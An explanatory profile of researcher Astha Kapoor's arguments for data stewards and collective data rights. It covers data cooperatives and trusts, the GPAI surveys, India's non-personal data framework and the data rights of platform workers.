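# Astha Kapoor on data stewardship, collective data rights and AI governance

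## Who is Astha Kapoor, and why does she think individual consent is not enough?

Astha Kapoor is an Indian researcher and policy adviser who works on data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect data, who may use it and who gains from it. She co-founded and directs the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru that studies technology and society. Most data protection law relies on each person agreeing to the use of their own data. Kapoor argues that this leaves communities exposed because so much data concerns groups, and that communities need institutions to bargain over data for them. In Data2X's *Reclaiming Power in the Digital Age* (2026), a profile based on a podcast interview, she describes the goal as a "big public" of people who bargain together, as a counterweight to Big Tech and Big Government.

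### From welfare policy to data

Her background is in public policy, chiefly the use of technology to deliver welfare. According to the MyData conference biography *Astha Kapoor* (2020), she did research at Future State and at the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union of women in India's informal economy. She also consulted for MicroSave and Dalberg, advised Azim Premji's Philanthropic Initiatives, and worked at the government's Planning Commission, which at the time drew up India's five-year plans.

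She co-founded Aapti in 2019 and leads its Data Economy Lab, which tests ways of sharing and governing data. The lab is a joint effort with Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and had studied more than 100 existing arrangements by October 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Practising data stewardship in India, early questions* (2020). Kapoor's contributor pages at Brookings and Tech Policy Press also list several advisory posts. She sat on the World Economic Forum's council on data equity in 2023–24, and on the Think20 task force on digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems for purposes such as identity and payments) during India's and Brazil's G20 presidencies. She has served on the advisory boards of the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge University and of India's urban data exchange, and she is on the board of the Global Partnership for Sustainable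 Data. She has also been a visiting fellow at the Ostrom Workshop, an Indiana University centre named for Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

Two government systems shaped the questions Kapoor brought to Aapti: Aadhaar, the biometric identity number that the Indian state issues to residents, and direct benefit transfer, which pays welfare straight into bank accounts. Data2X reports that she saw the promise of both, but also the harms to people who had to use them. In an interview from around 2022, she told the Mozilla Foundation that officials tend to assume digitising a service makes it easier and fairer to reach. Aapti's research starts from the suspicion that it may instead further exclude people who are already marginalised.

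India's migrant workers show how that can happen. They regularly hand over personal details, including biometrics, in return for subsidised grain or the right to work. Yet when the 2020 lockdown sent millions of them home at short notice, many on foot, the government told Parliament that it had no data on how many had died. A civil society group built a real-time dashboard of migrants' movements, but it lacked proper consent protocols and gave the workers no control over it. The Ada Lovelace Institute article, which sets out the lab's early thinking, treats the surplus of data and the lack of it as one problem because the workers had no power over either.

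### What a steward is, and what it owes

For Kapoor, a *data steward* is an independent intermediary that decides or negotiates how data is used on behalf of the people it concerns. Those people include anyone affected by its use, even if the data did not come from them. A steward might be a data cooperative, run by its members, or a data trust, run by trustees. Others use the word more loosely. In *Who looks after the data?*, a podcast with Kapoor and Lee, Jack Hardinges of the Open Data Institute defines stewardship as collecting, maintaining and sharing data. Nearly every organisation now does those things, but Kapoor does not think that makes them all stewards.

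Unlike an ordinary holder of data, a steward usually has a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care in another's interest, as doctors have towards their patients. Loyalty means that the steward acts solely for the people it represents and has no stake of its own in the data. Care means that it must not be negligent. If it lets a research company see the data, for instance, it must make sure that the company stores the data securely and keeps to the agreed rules. The people it represents can go to court if it breaches its fiduciary duty.

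*Collective data rights* are rights over data that a group holds or exercises, beyond the rights of each member. This is the least settled of these ideas, and Kapoor's argument that individual consent is not enough depends on it.

### The case against notice and consent

Data protection law mostly involves people through "notice and consent", in which a company tells its users what it will collect and why, and each user accepts or refuses. Kapoor sets out her objections to this approach in her chapter of *Emerging Trends in Data Governance* (2023), from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's backgrounder *What is data stewardship, and how could it address questions of power* (November 2021) covers the argument in more detail, cites three of her papers and defines a steward in nearly the same words as she does.

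The most familiar complaint about individual consent is that it burdens the user. Notices are long and hard to follow, so people agree to arrangements that they would reject if they understood them. Kapoor cites a New America article for this, not any measurement of her own. On the podcast she gave the example of the cookie banner, where everyone presses whatever is easiest. She would like consent to be dynamic, so that last week's click does not bind someone for ever, and granular, so that giving health data to a doctor does not mean giving it to a drug company. But these changes would add to the burden by requiring more decisions, and she concedes that taking part in every decision is "quite cumbersome".

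Even a user who reads all the terms may have no real choice, because refusing them often means losing the service. The Heinrich Böll Foundation gives the example of Zoom, where someone who dislikes the terms may still have to accept them or miss the meeting.

Individual consent also fails to protect people who never saw the notice. Millions of users shared their data with Facebook without foreseeing that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, might use it to influence voters, and the consequences reached well beyond those users. Kapoor opens her own chapter with the same scandal, but she describes the data as collected without consent, so the case shows that the consent rule was broken as much as that the rule is inadequate. Genetic testing is a clearer example because even perfect consent from the customer doesn't protect their blood relatives. Tennison (2024) points out in *Developing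 a Framework for Collective Data Rights* that a test also reveals information about these relatives, whom nobody will usually inform or ask.

Removing names does not solve this either. Anonymised records still support conclusions about groups, such as how people of a certain age behave or whether members of a certain economic class tend to be less healthy. The privacy researcher Nathaniel Raymond calls this "demographically identifiable information", which can be used to classify or track a group without identifying any of its members. Data protection law generally stops applying once a record can no longer be linked to a person, even though an insurer or a police force can still act on patterns in the data.

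The last step in the argument is that data becomes more valuable when it is combined. A researcher can learn very little from one patient's record but may be able to answer a question with several thousand. Kapoor's example is people with multiple sclerosis who might want to pool their records and direct research towards their own questions but have no way to do so. Because the value lies in the combined data, a platform loses almost nothing when one user leaves, so individuals have no bargaining power. Kapoor calls data "a relational good", meaning that data about individuals affects groups and data about groups affects individuals.

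Legislators could deal with unreadable notices and take-it-or-leave-it terms by regulating companies more strictly, without creating a collective right. But even a perfect consent form would not solve the problems of effects on relatives, inferences about groups and the weak position of a person bargaining alone. Kapoor's argument depends mostly on these three problems.

### The neighbourhoods missing from the map

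Her best illustration involves no personal data. She told the Mozilla Foundation that "the map is dark" for some communities in Bengaluru, which do not appear on Google Maps.

This harms residents, because visitors cannot navigate to them and customers cannot find their small businesses. A community that is invisible to the government and private companies may also lack lamp posts or pavements and have terrible roads. People with smartphones generate a lot of data and people without them do not, which is part of why the poorest places remain the least visible.

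Kapoor thinks that these gaps should be mapped, but the maps could be used in ways that the residents might not choose. Images showing which parts of a city are dense and which are open can influence rents, access to schools and where construction companies invest. If the residents belong to a religious minority, the maps also give better information to a state that wants to discriminate against them. Kapoor says that there are many examples of such targeting, but she names none in the interview and does not claim that it happened in the Bengaluru neighbourhoods. The case is therefore weak evidence about Bengaluru, though it is still a good test of consent.

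Notice and consent are hard to apply here. A satellite image of a street identifies no one, so the law gives nobody a right to refuse it. Even if the law did, one household's refusal would not remove the street from the image, and its agreement could hardly bind the neighbours. A right to refuse also would not help people whose problem is that no data exists, because they need more data, collected on terms they can influence.

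Some communities have photographed their own areas to fill the gaps. Kapoor notes that this takes a lot of organising, and usually a non-profit or similar body to recruit volunteers. She wants such bodies to also act as intermediaries, with a fiduciary responsibility to represent the neighbourhood to the government and technology companies. By her account, such institutions did not yet exist in any meaningful, regulated way.

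### Which rights follow

Four collective rights follow from this reasoning. A group should be consulted about what data others collect on it and why. It should also be able to negotiate with whoever uses the data. In *Collective bargaining on digital platforms and data stewardship*, Kapoor calls for this right for platform workers, whose exploitation she sees as a matter of both data rights and labour rights. A group's members should be able to delegate these decisions to a steward, and the group should share in the value its data produces.

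Jeni Tennison, who founded the campaign Connected by Data and used to run the Open Data Institute, arrived at a different list. She sorts the controls that a community might have into three groups:

- before and during a system's use, a say in its design, including through impact assessments, and possibly the power to withhold consent;
- afterwards, independent review and redress for harm;
- throughout, transparency about the system's existence, its workings, its data and its effects.

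Tennison and Kapoor both include consultation. Tennison is concerned mainly with what a community can do about a system that affects it, and is much more specific about redress and transparency. A group's other powers depend on these, since people cannot object to a system they have never heard of. Kapoor puts more weight on bargaining, delegation and a share of the proceeds, and is concerned mainly with who negotiates with the company.

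Tennison also addressed a doubt that applies to both of them, whether equality, consumer and public law already give enough protection. Her campaign commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three invented British cases in which an algorithm harms people without using data about them. In one, London's Metropolitan Police allocates patrols using anonymised crime statistics and sends more officers, with stop-and-search powers, into neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. The force would have to consider the effect on equality but could then lawfully carry on. Residents could seek judicial review within three months, at a cost of at least £20,000 to £30,000, with no prospect of damages, and freedom of information law would let the police withhold how the system allocates patrols. The case is hypothetical and the law is British, so it proves nothing directly about India, but it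 does show that a group can have very little legal recourse even in a country with well-developed equality law.

### Does she reject individual rights?

In MyData's *In this together* (2023), four organisations, including Aapti, argued that individual rights are necessary but not sufficient, and that collective action is often stronger when it builds on them. One person who uses their right to see the data a company holds can expose a systemic problem, which a group can then fight. The organisations disagreed with advocates who present individual and collective rights as rivals. Vinay Narayan and Avani Airan wrote for Aapti; Kapoor was not an author.

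Her position is compatible with theirs, because she thinks individual rights are not enough but does not object to keeping them. In the CCG chapter she calls the Indian bill's shift towards protection "welcome and important", but objects that the bill also dropped the means of strengthening community rights and spreading value. In June 2023 she joined a panel at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. Tennison's *Collective, democratic and just*, written for that panel, says that collective approaches "complement individual rights".

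Privacy law encourages organisations to collect as little data as possible, and Kapoor complains that this focus prevents people from sharing data for causes they care about. MyData and its co-authors also read the EU's Data Governance Act as saying that only the individual can exercise rights under the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, and cannot delegate them to a cooperative. Tennison, citing the legal scholar Asaf Lubin, raises the possibility that collective rights could undermine individual ones or create unjust groupings.

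How serious that last worry is depends on where a group's rights come from. Under what *In this together* calls choice theory, they are the pooled choices of the members. Under interest theory, the group has interests of its own, which may take priority over a member's. The ideal Kapoor described on the podcast sounds like choice theory. She would have several stewards, one for her health data and another for her mobility data, and would decide where she wanted only to be informed and where to take an active part. That suits a group people join, but people whose homes appear in a satellite image didn't choose to be grouped together and can't leave the group. A shopkeeper there may want the street on the map while the family next door would rather stay off it, and a steward would have to decide between them. In 2020, the Data Economy Lab listed how to define a community among its unanswered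 questions, because data communities lack clear boundaries and one person may belong to several whose interests conflict.

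## How would a data steward work, and have any succeeded?

A steward would settle a dispute like the one between the shopkeeper and the family next door differently depending on who runs it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's backgrounder, which draws on Aapti's research, describes four main forms of steward.

| Form | Who decides | What binds the steward | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, by one member, one vote | The members' votes and the cooperative's rules | Members have similar experiences and want to decide together |
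| Data commons | The community, under rules it writes itself | Whatever the community agrees, often informally | The data needs little oversight, such as a group's pooled travel data |
| Data trust | Trustees, on behalf of the beneficiaries | Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care | Decisions are complex, or misuse could do serious harm |
| Data advocate | The people it represents, whom it informs and organises | Its own constitution, much like a trade union | People need to win rights or redress before they can set up another form |

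A cooperative and a trust differ mainly in what people can do when things go wrong. Members of a cooperative can outvote its managers, while beneficiaries of a trust can take the trustees to court. The two can overlap, because a contract can place fiduciary duties on a cooperative or a company. Countries without English-style trust law would have to create those duties by contract.

A commons is looser than a cooperative or a trust, and a community may use one as a first step towards either. People do not usually think of advocates as stewards, but advocates can create demand for stewardship by showing people what they stand to gain from it.

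### A patients' group makes its choice

If several thousand people with diabetes wanted to share their medical records with researchers, they could form a cooperative or appoint trustees, depending on what they wanted the steward to do.

If people who pool their data mainly want to steer research towards questions that matter to them, a cooperative makes sense, since they know their own priorities best. If they expect regular requests from universities and drug companies, each with its own contract and security arrangements, trustees could probably judge these better than the members could by voting.

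Because medical data is sensitive, people take more interest in decisions about it, which helps a cooperative. But nobody can undo a leak of medical records, which is a reason to want trustees with a legal duty of care.

The choice between a cooperative and a trust also depends on how much time the patients want to spend on it. Voting on every request takes a lot of effort from people who are already managing an illness, and it doesn't guarantee that they understand what they are voting on. If only a few vote, they make the decisions for everyone else. A cooperative would therefore suit a small group with a clear research agenda, while a large group that mostly wants safe access would do better with a trust.

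MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data, combines voting with expert review. It is one of three case studies in *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a 2021 study for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative of governments, researchers, companies and civil society. ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed MIDATA, which dates from 2015. Members pay a one-off fee of 40 Swiss francs.

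A researcher who wants data from MIDATA has to pass three checks. An ethics board reviews the proposal and can reject it. The general assembly must then approve it by a simple majority. Finally, each person decides whether to release their own data to that project, and can withdraw consent later.

This protects people who would rather stay out, even if the majority disagrees. It doesn't fully protect members' relatives, though, because MIDATA can hold genomic data and relatives who have not joined get no vote.

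### The ladder of participation

In *Nudging Towards Data Equity* (2021), Kapoor and Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation in California argue that stewards can make society more equal by giving people a greater say in decisions about data. They connect equity to "ladders" of participation, on which people gain influence as they climb.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's backgrounder describes four levels of this kind. In the diabetes example, they would look like this:

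- **Informing:** the steward tells patients who is using their records and why.
- **Consulting:** it asks for their views but makes the decision itself.
- **Collaborating:** patients help to design the rules for access.
- **Empowering:** patients make the decisions.

A steward needn't involve everyone at the highest level. Some people only want to know what is happening, and they may change their minds later. A steward could run a survey, which is cheap but gives people little chance to learn about the question or discuss it. Elected representatives save everyone else time, though a narrow interest group may gain control of them. A steward could instead pick 10 to 40 people at random to study requests and set rules, but their decisions would only be as good as the information they received.

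The steward has to make sure that data users comply with whatever the members decide. One way is to use a *trusted research environment*, a secure system in which researchers run their analysis where the data is stored and take away only the results. A permanent log of who used the data, when and for what purpose would let members check on the steward too.

The link between participation and equality is still largely a hypothesis. Kapoor and Whitt call their evidence conceptual and anecdotal, and want research on how stewards perform in practice. More participation may not always help. People with more time, confidence and information tend to speak up more, so a steward that relies on active members could reproduce inequalities within the group.

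### Who pays?

Trustees, lawyers and secure servers cost money, and whoever pays for them may want something in return. In 2020 Kapoor and Aditi Ramesh, then her colleague at Aapti, argued in *Principles for Revenue Models of Data Stewardship* that a steward needs its own income, or else technology companies, data buyers or the state could co-opt it. Kapoor and Ramesh looked for models among institutions that already manage something valuable for other people.

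One example is Alaska's Permanent Fund, from which Ramesh and Kapoor take the principle that profits from a shared resource belong to the community. The state pays royalties from oil, gas and minerals into the fund, a board invests the money, and residents receive a yearly dividend. At the time, the fund held about $66 billion and paid each resident around $1,200 a year. The drawback is that a dividend gives people money but no say over what is extracted, and a data steward that paid one could pay out more if it sold more data.

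A data steward could instead work like a trade union, whose members pay regular dues and have an elected committee negotiate for them. The steward could charge annual or quarterly fees and bargain with technology companies over how they use the data. It would then answer to its members because they would be paying for it. But the people Kapoor is most worried about, such as India's migrant workers, are among those least able to afford dues.

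Ramesh and Kapoor also compare two kinds of financial adviser. Commission-based advisers earn money from the products they sell, so they have a reason to recommend products the client does not need. Fee-only advisers charge the client directly. A steward that took a cut of every data sale would be like the commission-based adviser, because it would gain from approving a doubtful buyer, collecting more data than it needed or discouraging members from leaving.

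Ramesh and Kapoor say stewards should not sell data unless the community is actively involved in the decisions. Without that involvement, a steward risks becoming "yet another data holder", as exploitative as the platforms it was supposed to counter.

Few stewards have been able to support themselves financially. When GPAI's researchers surveyed people running stewardship projects in 2021, most depended on philanthropy, public funding or private investment, and only a quarter described any earned income. MIDATA appeared to rely mainly on grants and other private investment. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of American gig workers, earned money, all of it at the time from selling aggregated data and insights. Ramesh and Kapoor deliberately left grants and running costs out of their paper, so they show where a steward's income might come from but not whether it would cover its costs.

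### The search for a working data trust

The survey was part of the most systematic attempt to find out whether stewardship works. GPAI commissioned Aapti and the Open Data Institute (ODI) to carry it out, and asked Aapti to review the law in 11 jurisdictions. A 2022 follow-up covered possible data trusts for climate action.

Kapoor co-wrote all three studies. She wrote the survey report with Soujanya Sridharan of Aapti and Jack Hardinges and Joe Massey of the ODI, and the legal review with Amrita Nanda and Bilal Mohamed of Aapti. She did this work as a commissioned researcher, not as one of GPAI's own experts. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021) does not list her as a member of the working group or its data trusts committee, and the 2022 report does not list her among the experts or observers.

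The survey drew 45 responses, from 22 practitioners and 23 experts. The researchers asked the practitioners which of six functions of a data trust their projects performed:

- giving people a platform to pool data;
- letting them set terms for its use;
- negotiating with data users on those terms;
- appointing expert trustees;
- binding the trustees with strong fiduciary duties;
- preventing misuse and acting on breaches.

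On average, practitioners said their projects performed between four and five functions. The trustee's role was the hardest to put into practice, and appointing trustees was clearly the least common function.

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, since practitioners were describing their own projects. The experts were gloomier. Two-thirds of them had often seen projects that pooled data, but they had rarely seen any of the other five functions.

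The researchers also looked more closely at the seven projects that claimed all six functions. One respondent had not named the project, two projects were not yet active, two developed technology for data trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a trust. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain data about themselves. The researchers could not establish that it had trustees with fiduciary duties, and the organisation agreed that it did not yet meet the definition, so they had found no complete data trust.

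This negative result is fairly convincing because people leading the work had reason to hope for a better one. Neil Lawrence, who proposed data trusts in 2016, co-led the GPAI project, and Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's vice-president, co-chaired the working group. The survey is a weaker guide to how many stewards of other kinds have succeeded. Half the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and 80% were less than five years old or not yet running, so it was too early to say which would last. The three case studies, MIDATA, Driver's Seat and the American non-profit Open Humans, cannot show how a typical project fares, because the researchers chose them for being among the most promising examples.

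Open Humans, which had 12,364 members in September 2021, shows that a steward can operate without trustees or a members' vote on every request. Each member decides which research projects may use their data, and the community reviews projects in public and can remove them. This form of stewardship still relies heavily on individual consent, and grants pay for it.

Interest in data trusts was concentrated in Europe and North America, where 37 of the 45 respondents worked. The researchers suggest that stronger data rights there may explain this. The concentration may also reflect how they recruited respondents, since they began with around 100 practitioners and experts and then spread the survey through newsletters, social media and respondents' contacts.

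### Why the law makes trusts difficult

Aapti's legal review covered Germany, England and Wales, India, Canada, South Africa, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Brazil and Ghana. Kapoor and her co-authors assessed whether each place had the data rights, data-sharing policies and fiduciary obligations that a trust needs. If people have no right to move their data, for example, they have little to hand over to a trustee.

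Some countries with good digital infrastructure lacked the necessary rights. Canada, Australia and South Korea had not clearly recognised a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another. Brazil had recognised this right, but a November 2020 survey found that nearly 60% of technology companies there were not yet complying with its data protection law.

Fiduciary duties are also hard to transfer from one legal system to another. In Ghana, company directors owe them to the company and not to its shareholders, so people who put their data into a company could not assume that its directors had to act for them. Even in England, lawyers disagree about whether trust law can apply to data. Advisers to the ODI thought it unsuitable because data cannot be property under existing law. Ben McFarlane of Oxford University replied that a trust could hold people's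 rights over data instead of the data itself.

Kapoor and her co-authors concluded that data trusts were a poor fit for many legal systems and that cooperatives or other forms might work better. They left open what a minority in a trust could do if it objected to a collective decision.

### London cyclists, Peruvian migrants and Indian farmers

For GPAI's climate study, *Enabling Data Sharing for Social Benefit Through Data Trusts*, Aapti and the ODI worked with more than 50 organisations to design three possible trusts. One would pool data on cyclists' journeys in London to help improve cycle routes. Another would help small farmers in India get advice tailored to their land. The third would look after accounts of displacement from Indigenous communities in Peru. The researchers then assessed each design against eight criteria: the community's incentive to take part, its digital skills,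 leadership, demand for the data, data rights, legal structure, technology and funding.

London did best, with five positive marks and three mixed ones. Peru had two positive, four mixed and two negative marks. The Indian trust had no positive marks, four mixed and four negative. The researchers found neither a clear reason for farmers to join nor a likely source of funding. Digital literacy was low, and India then had no data protection law to give farmers rights they could delegate.

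The people the trusts were meant to serve had little part in designing them. The researchers did not speak directly to London cyclists or displaced Indigenous communities and had only limited contact with Indian farmers. They acknowledged this and recommended a longer, more participatory process. Even the London trust was still only a design in November 2022. GPAI was inviting interested parties to explore building it, and its working group had moved on to displacement around Lake Chad. It also advised policymakers to consider institutions that give communities power over data without fiduciary trustees.

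The results for India matter most for Kapoor's argument, because she wants stewardship to help people whom the data economy has left out. They also bear on a 2022 plan for a data cooperative with Megha, a farmers' cooperative in Gujarat that belongs to the SEWA network. Megha's farmers are already organised, so nobody has to persuade strangers to form a group or find someone credible to lead them. That deals with some of the obstacles in the climate study, but the farmers would still need a practical reason to pool data, the skills to manage it and money to keep going. A working data cooperative there would support Kapoor's argument much more strongly than another project in London or Zurich, particularly if it won farmers better terms from a buyer or lender.

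### Would stewards reduce data extraction?

Even a well-run steward might leave the wider data economy much as it is. Ramesh and Kapoor point out that one organisation can use data without stopping another from using it. This makes data easy to share, but it also means that when users pool copies of their data elsewhere, the platform keeps what it has and carries on collecting.

Some stewards would even increase the amount of data collected. The London cycling trust would have used a phone app to record people's location and movement. Cyclists might be happy with that if it led to safer roads, but the trust would not limit what other apps record about them.

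David Pozen and Lina Khan make a related criticism of *information fiduciaries*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to place fiduciary duties on companies that hold people's data. They object that this would leave intact the business models that set companies against their users. Kapoor's stewards avoid part of this problem because they are independent of the companies, but their duties do not bind the platforms or change the platforms' business models.

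Her best answer is that a steward can bargain over data collection as well as data sharing. For instance, it could press a delivery company to stop tracking workers once they log off. To succeed, it would need a legal right to refuse on its members' behalf, or enough members for their refusal to hurt the company. In 2022 it was unproven whether people could delegate their data rights to a trust, even under the UK's version of the GDPR. A steward with 1,000 members would also have little leverage over a platform with millions of users.

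## What data rights has she sought for Indian communities and platform workers?

A legal right over data would give a steward leverage that it cannot get from a small membership. In July 2020, an Indian government committee proposed such rights for communities. Kapoor shared the committee's aim but came to criticize its plan.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had set up the committee in 2019 under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys. Its subject was *non-personal data*, which does not identify an individual. Some of this data, such as weather readings, never concerned a person, and some began as personal records that were later anonymised. According to *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, PRS Legislative Research's summary of the July draft, the committee wanted companies and public bodies to share this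 data for its economic and social value. It also recognised a category called community data, which is raw data from a group of people, such as the datasets of a public electricity utility.

### Four roles, and what Kapoor found wrong with them

The draft created four roles. For medical records, they would work roughly like this:

- the *data principal* is whoever the data is about, which could be a person, a company or a community, such as people with diabetes;
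- the *data custodian* is the hospital that collects and stores the data, and it has to act in the principal's best interest;
- the *data trustee* exercises the principal's rights, and here it would be the Ministry of Health;
- the *data trust* holds data from several custodians under common rules for sharing it.

Joshi (2020), in *Non-Personal Data*, describes the committee's version of a trust as a data pool that public authorities would manage. It has little in common with the trusts Kapoor studied for GPAI, whose independent trustees owe duties to the people the data comes from.

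Under the draft, an organisation could ask a custodian for data for a sovereign purpose such as national security, for the public interest, or for an economic purpose such as helping smaller firms compete. It would get raw data for free but pay a fair price for data that a company had put a lot of work into. It could not ask for algorithms. If a custodian refused a request, a new regulator would decide.

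In a 2020 opinion article for The Hindu, Kapoor agreed that data should serve more than the commercial interests of a few large companies, and that communities need some control over it. She thought the committee was premature because India did not yet have a personal data protection law. Most of her article, though, was about how little the draft explained the parties' obligations to one another.

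The draft gave examples of communities, such as citizens' groups in a neighbourhood, but left their rights and functions unclear. It also did not address how inequalities within a community could carry over into its data rights. Kapoor suggested that the committee could have learned from Indigenous data governance, where people had already worked on collective rights.

She was harsher about custodians, because the draft suggested that they could make money from the data they held. A hospital that sells access to records has a reason to sell more, whether or not patients benefit. The draft also did not explain whose interest a custodian should serve when several communities had a claim on the same data.

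Kapoor believes trustees should have a fiduciary duty to the community and negotiate for it with companies and regulators. The draft did not explain how a community would come to trust its trustee, or what entitled the trustee to act on its behalf. It also did not specify the powers, composition or functions of data trusts.

To address the conflict of interest, Kapoor suggested treating a data trust as a type of custodian. The trust would hold the pooled data, its trustees would represent the community, and its fiduciary duties would bar it from putting its own profit ahead of the patients. The hospitals and companies that collected the data would still have a conflict of interest, however. Kapoor gave the idea a single sentence and did not say who would choose the trustees.

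### The December revision

The committee received more than 1,500 responses and published a second version in December 2020, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020). On paper, this version addressed several of Kapoor's complaints.

| Kapoor's complaint | December 2020 revision | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Communities had no clear rights | Any group with common interests that interacts socially or economically has a right to benefit from its data and a right to protection from harm | Which right comes first when the two conflict |
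| Custodians could profit from the data | Custodians owe the community a duty of care, and can charge for processing the data they share but not for collecting it | Ordinary data sales between companies, which the committee left alone |
| Trustees had no clear duty of loyalty | Trustees must be government bodies or non-profits, owe a duty of care, and must make sure others use the data only in the community's interests | How a community could enforce this, beyond making a complaint |
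| Trusts had no stated powers | Data trusts no longer appear among the roles, and trustees manage the shared data | Who would keep trustees independent of the state |

The revised trustee had a narrower job than Kapoor's steward. It would assemble a "high-value dataset" from data that custodians already held and share it for the public good. A citizens' group in Whitefield, a Bengaluru neighbourhood, could do this with solid waste data, and a farmers' organisation with soil and rainfall data. If a company refused to hand over its data, the trustee could go to the regulator, but it had no power to stop the company from collecting data or to bargain over how the company used data in its own business.

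Each dataset would also have only one trustee, so a Whitefield resident who distrusted the citizens' group could not choose another. Kapoor wants people to have a choice of stewards. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, also object to the lack of choice and warn that the state could have a conflict of interest. A health department, for example, might share data that harms a community while serving as the trustee meant to protect it. Mishra and Agarwal cite a 2019 press report that the road transport ministry had sold two databases to private buyers without proper consent.

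Aapti's submission on the revised draft was one of 704 on the government's MyGov consultation page, *Share your inputs on Draft Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020). Its covering note welcomed the consultation and asked the ministry to be equally open about future policies.

The same year, Kapoor and her colleague Amrita Nanda set out an alternative in *Non-personal data sharing* (2021). They compared mandatory and voluntary approaches around the world and concluded that India should move in stages, with the government building technical capacity, giving organisations reasons to share data, and running pilots before settling on a policy. An article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also favours incentives, such as tax breaks and public awards, and argues that companies are more likely to comply with a voluntary scheme.

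Incentives such as tax breaks probably won't persuade a company to share data if its advantage comes from being the only one that has it. Mishra and Agarwal expect companies to look for ways around compulsory sharing, and making a company hand data to a trustee chosen by the state does not necessarily give the community more control. Pilots would at least test whether communities can run these institutions before a law depends on them.

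### What became of the proposal

The committee could only make recommendations, and Mishra and Agarwal report that the government had not implemented them as of January 2026. A parliamentary committee wanted to regulate personal and non-personal data together, but the government later withdrew the bill, as the CCG volume notes. India's 2023 data protection act covers personal data. For non-personal data, the government has relied on policies and data-sharing platforms instead of a dedicated law.

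A draft policy from May 2022 focused on data the government collects. It proposed a programme to bring together public and private datasets for research and training AI, with a new office to set standards.

On 15 May 2026, a committee of senior civil servants approved a national framework for sharing government data. According to MeitY's *National Data Governance*, the framework is meant to help with policymaking, welfare, AI and private innovation. Its safeguards include limits on what recipients can use the data for, audits, and a ban on re-identifying people. The committee in charge of the framework has 15 places for officials and other representatives of public bodies, and invites industry to attend. It can add experts or other members, but no place is reserved for communities.

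The government has therefore kept the idea that data should circulate more freely but dropped the idea that communities should have rights over it. This matters for Kapoor's argument because sharing data does not by itself give a neighbourhood bargaining power. A technology company with good engineers could well gain more from a newly opened dataset than the people the data describes.

### Who would speak for the community?

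Suppose the Whitefield group had become a trustee. Its members might mostly be homeowners who want cleaner streets, while local waste pickers make their living from what the homeowners throw away. Data on where rubbish piles up could help the city hire a contractor and put the waste pickers out of work. Both groups belong to the community, but the homeowners are more likely to have the time and money to run a non-profit.

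Kapoor criticised the committee over this problem, which its revision partly addressed. Before approving a dataset, the regulator would check that a minimum number of "community entities" supported the trustee and that there had been a public consultation. But waste pickers may not have an organisation that the regulator could count, and attending a consultation could cost them a day's income.

Kapoor's own model offers the waste pickers more protection. They could sue a trustee who took money from the contractor, and in a cooperative each would have the same vote as a homeowner.

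The homeowners could still outvote the waste pickers, and a trustee could decide in good faith that clean streets matter more. Several stewards would help the waste pickers organise separately, but they could not remove their streets from the homeowners' map. They would need a right to block or at least delay some uses of the data. Kapoor's legal review for GPAI left open what a minority could do in this position, so her model reduces the problem of local hierarchies but does not solve it.

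That is a reason to design community rights carefully, not necessarily to abandon them. In *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, Nigam warns against rejecting the whole concept because of how the committee used it. Without these rights, a company or ministry often decides, and waste pickers have even less influence over those decisions.

### Working for an app

Kapoor applied her argument to delivery riders and taxi drivers in a February 2021 paper on collective bargaining for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation. These workers are an easier community to define because a platform has a record of everyone who works through it, and the platform is the obvious party for them to negotiate with.

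She began with Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company that announced pay cuts in four cities in 2020 even though its business was recovering from lockdown. Workers went on strike and demanded, among other things, that Swiggy stop basing their incentives on "silly ratings". Swiggy suspended the accounts of workers who did not complete a shift within a set time, which Kapoor calls the digital equivalent of firing them. It had withheld payments from strikers in Kerala the year before.

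*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, price, rate and discipline work. If a customer gives a driver a low rating without explaining why, the software might offer the driver less work or a smaller bonus. Drivers could argue with a human supervisor but not with an app, which also does not show them how it calculates their pay, so they compare notes to find out whether they are being treated fairly.

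The software also changes how people work. It shows drivers earnings targets when they try to log off, and some work longer than the law allows in order to reach them. Others charge customers for a shorter trip than they drove, hoping for a better rating. During the pandemic, delivery workers had to use Aarogya Setu, the Indian government's contact-tracing app, and companies showed customers the workers' temperature readings. Workers who refused could have lost their jobs.

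Kapoor draws on press reports and earlier research, including a study by Aapti, rather than a new survey. This evidence shows that these practices exist, but not how many Indian workers they affect.

### Why labour rights are not enough

Stronger labour law could deal with some of these problems, for instance by giving workers sick pay. Kapoor wants data rights as well because workers often cannot make a labour claim without data. In Britain, four Uber drivers sued the company for records of the time they had spent on the platform, which they needed to work out their hourly pay.

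She finds a precedent in a 1950 article by Herbert Sherman about employers' duty to produce data for collective bargaining. Unions wanted to "look at the books" to judge whether a company could afford higher wages. On a platform, the equivalent would include the data and rules that determine each worker's pay.

Kapoor also argues that the data belongs partly to the workers. They generate it whenever the app is on, including between jobs, but the platform pays them only for completed jobs. In support, she cites the category of community data in the committee's July draft, which she had criticised in the newspaper.

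That support had already weakened by the time her paper came out. The December revision exempted companies from sharing proprietary information about their employees, internal processes and productivity. A platform could have used this exemption to withhold much of what its drivers wanted to see.

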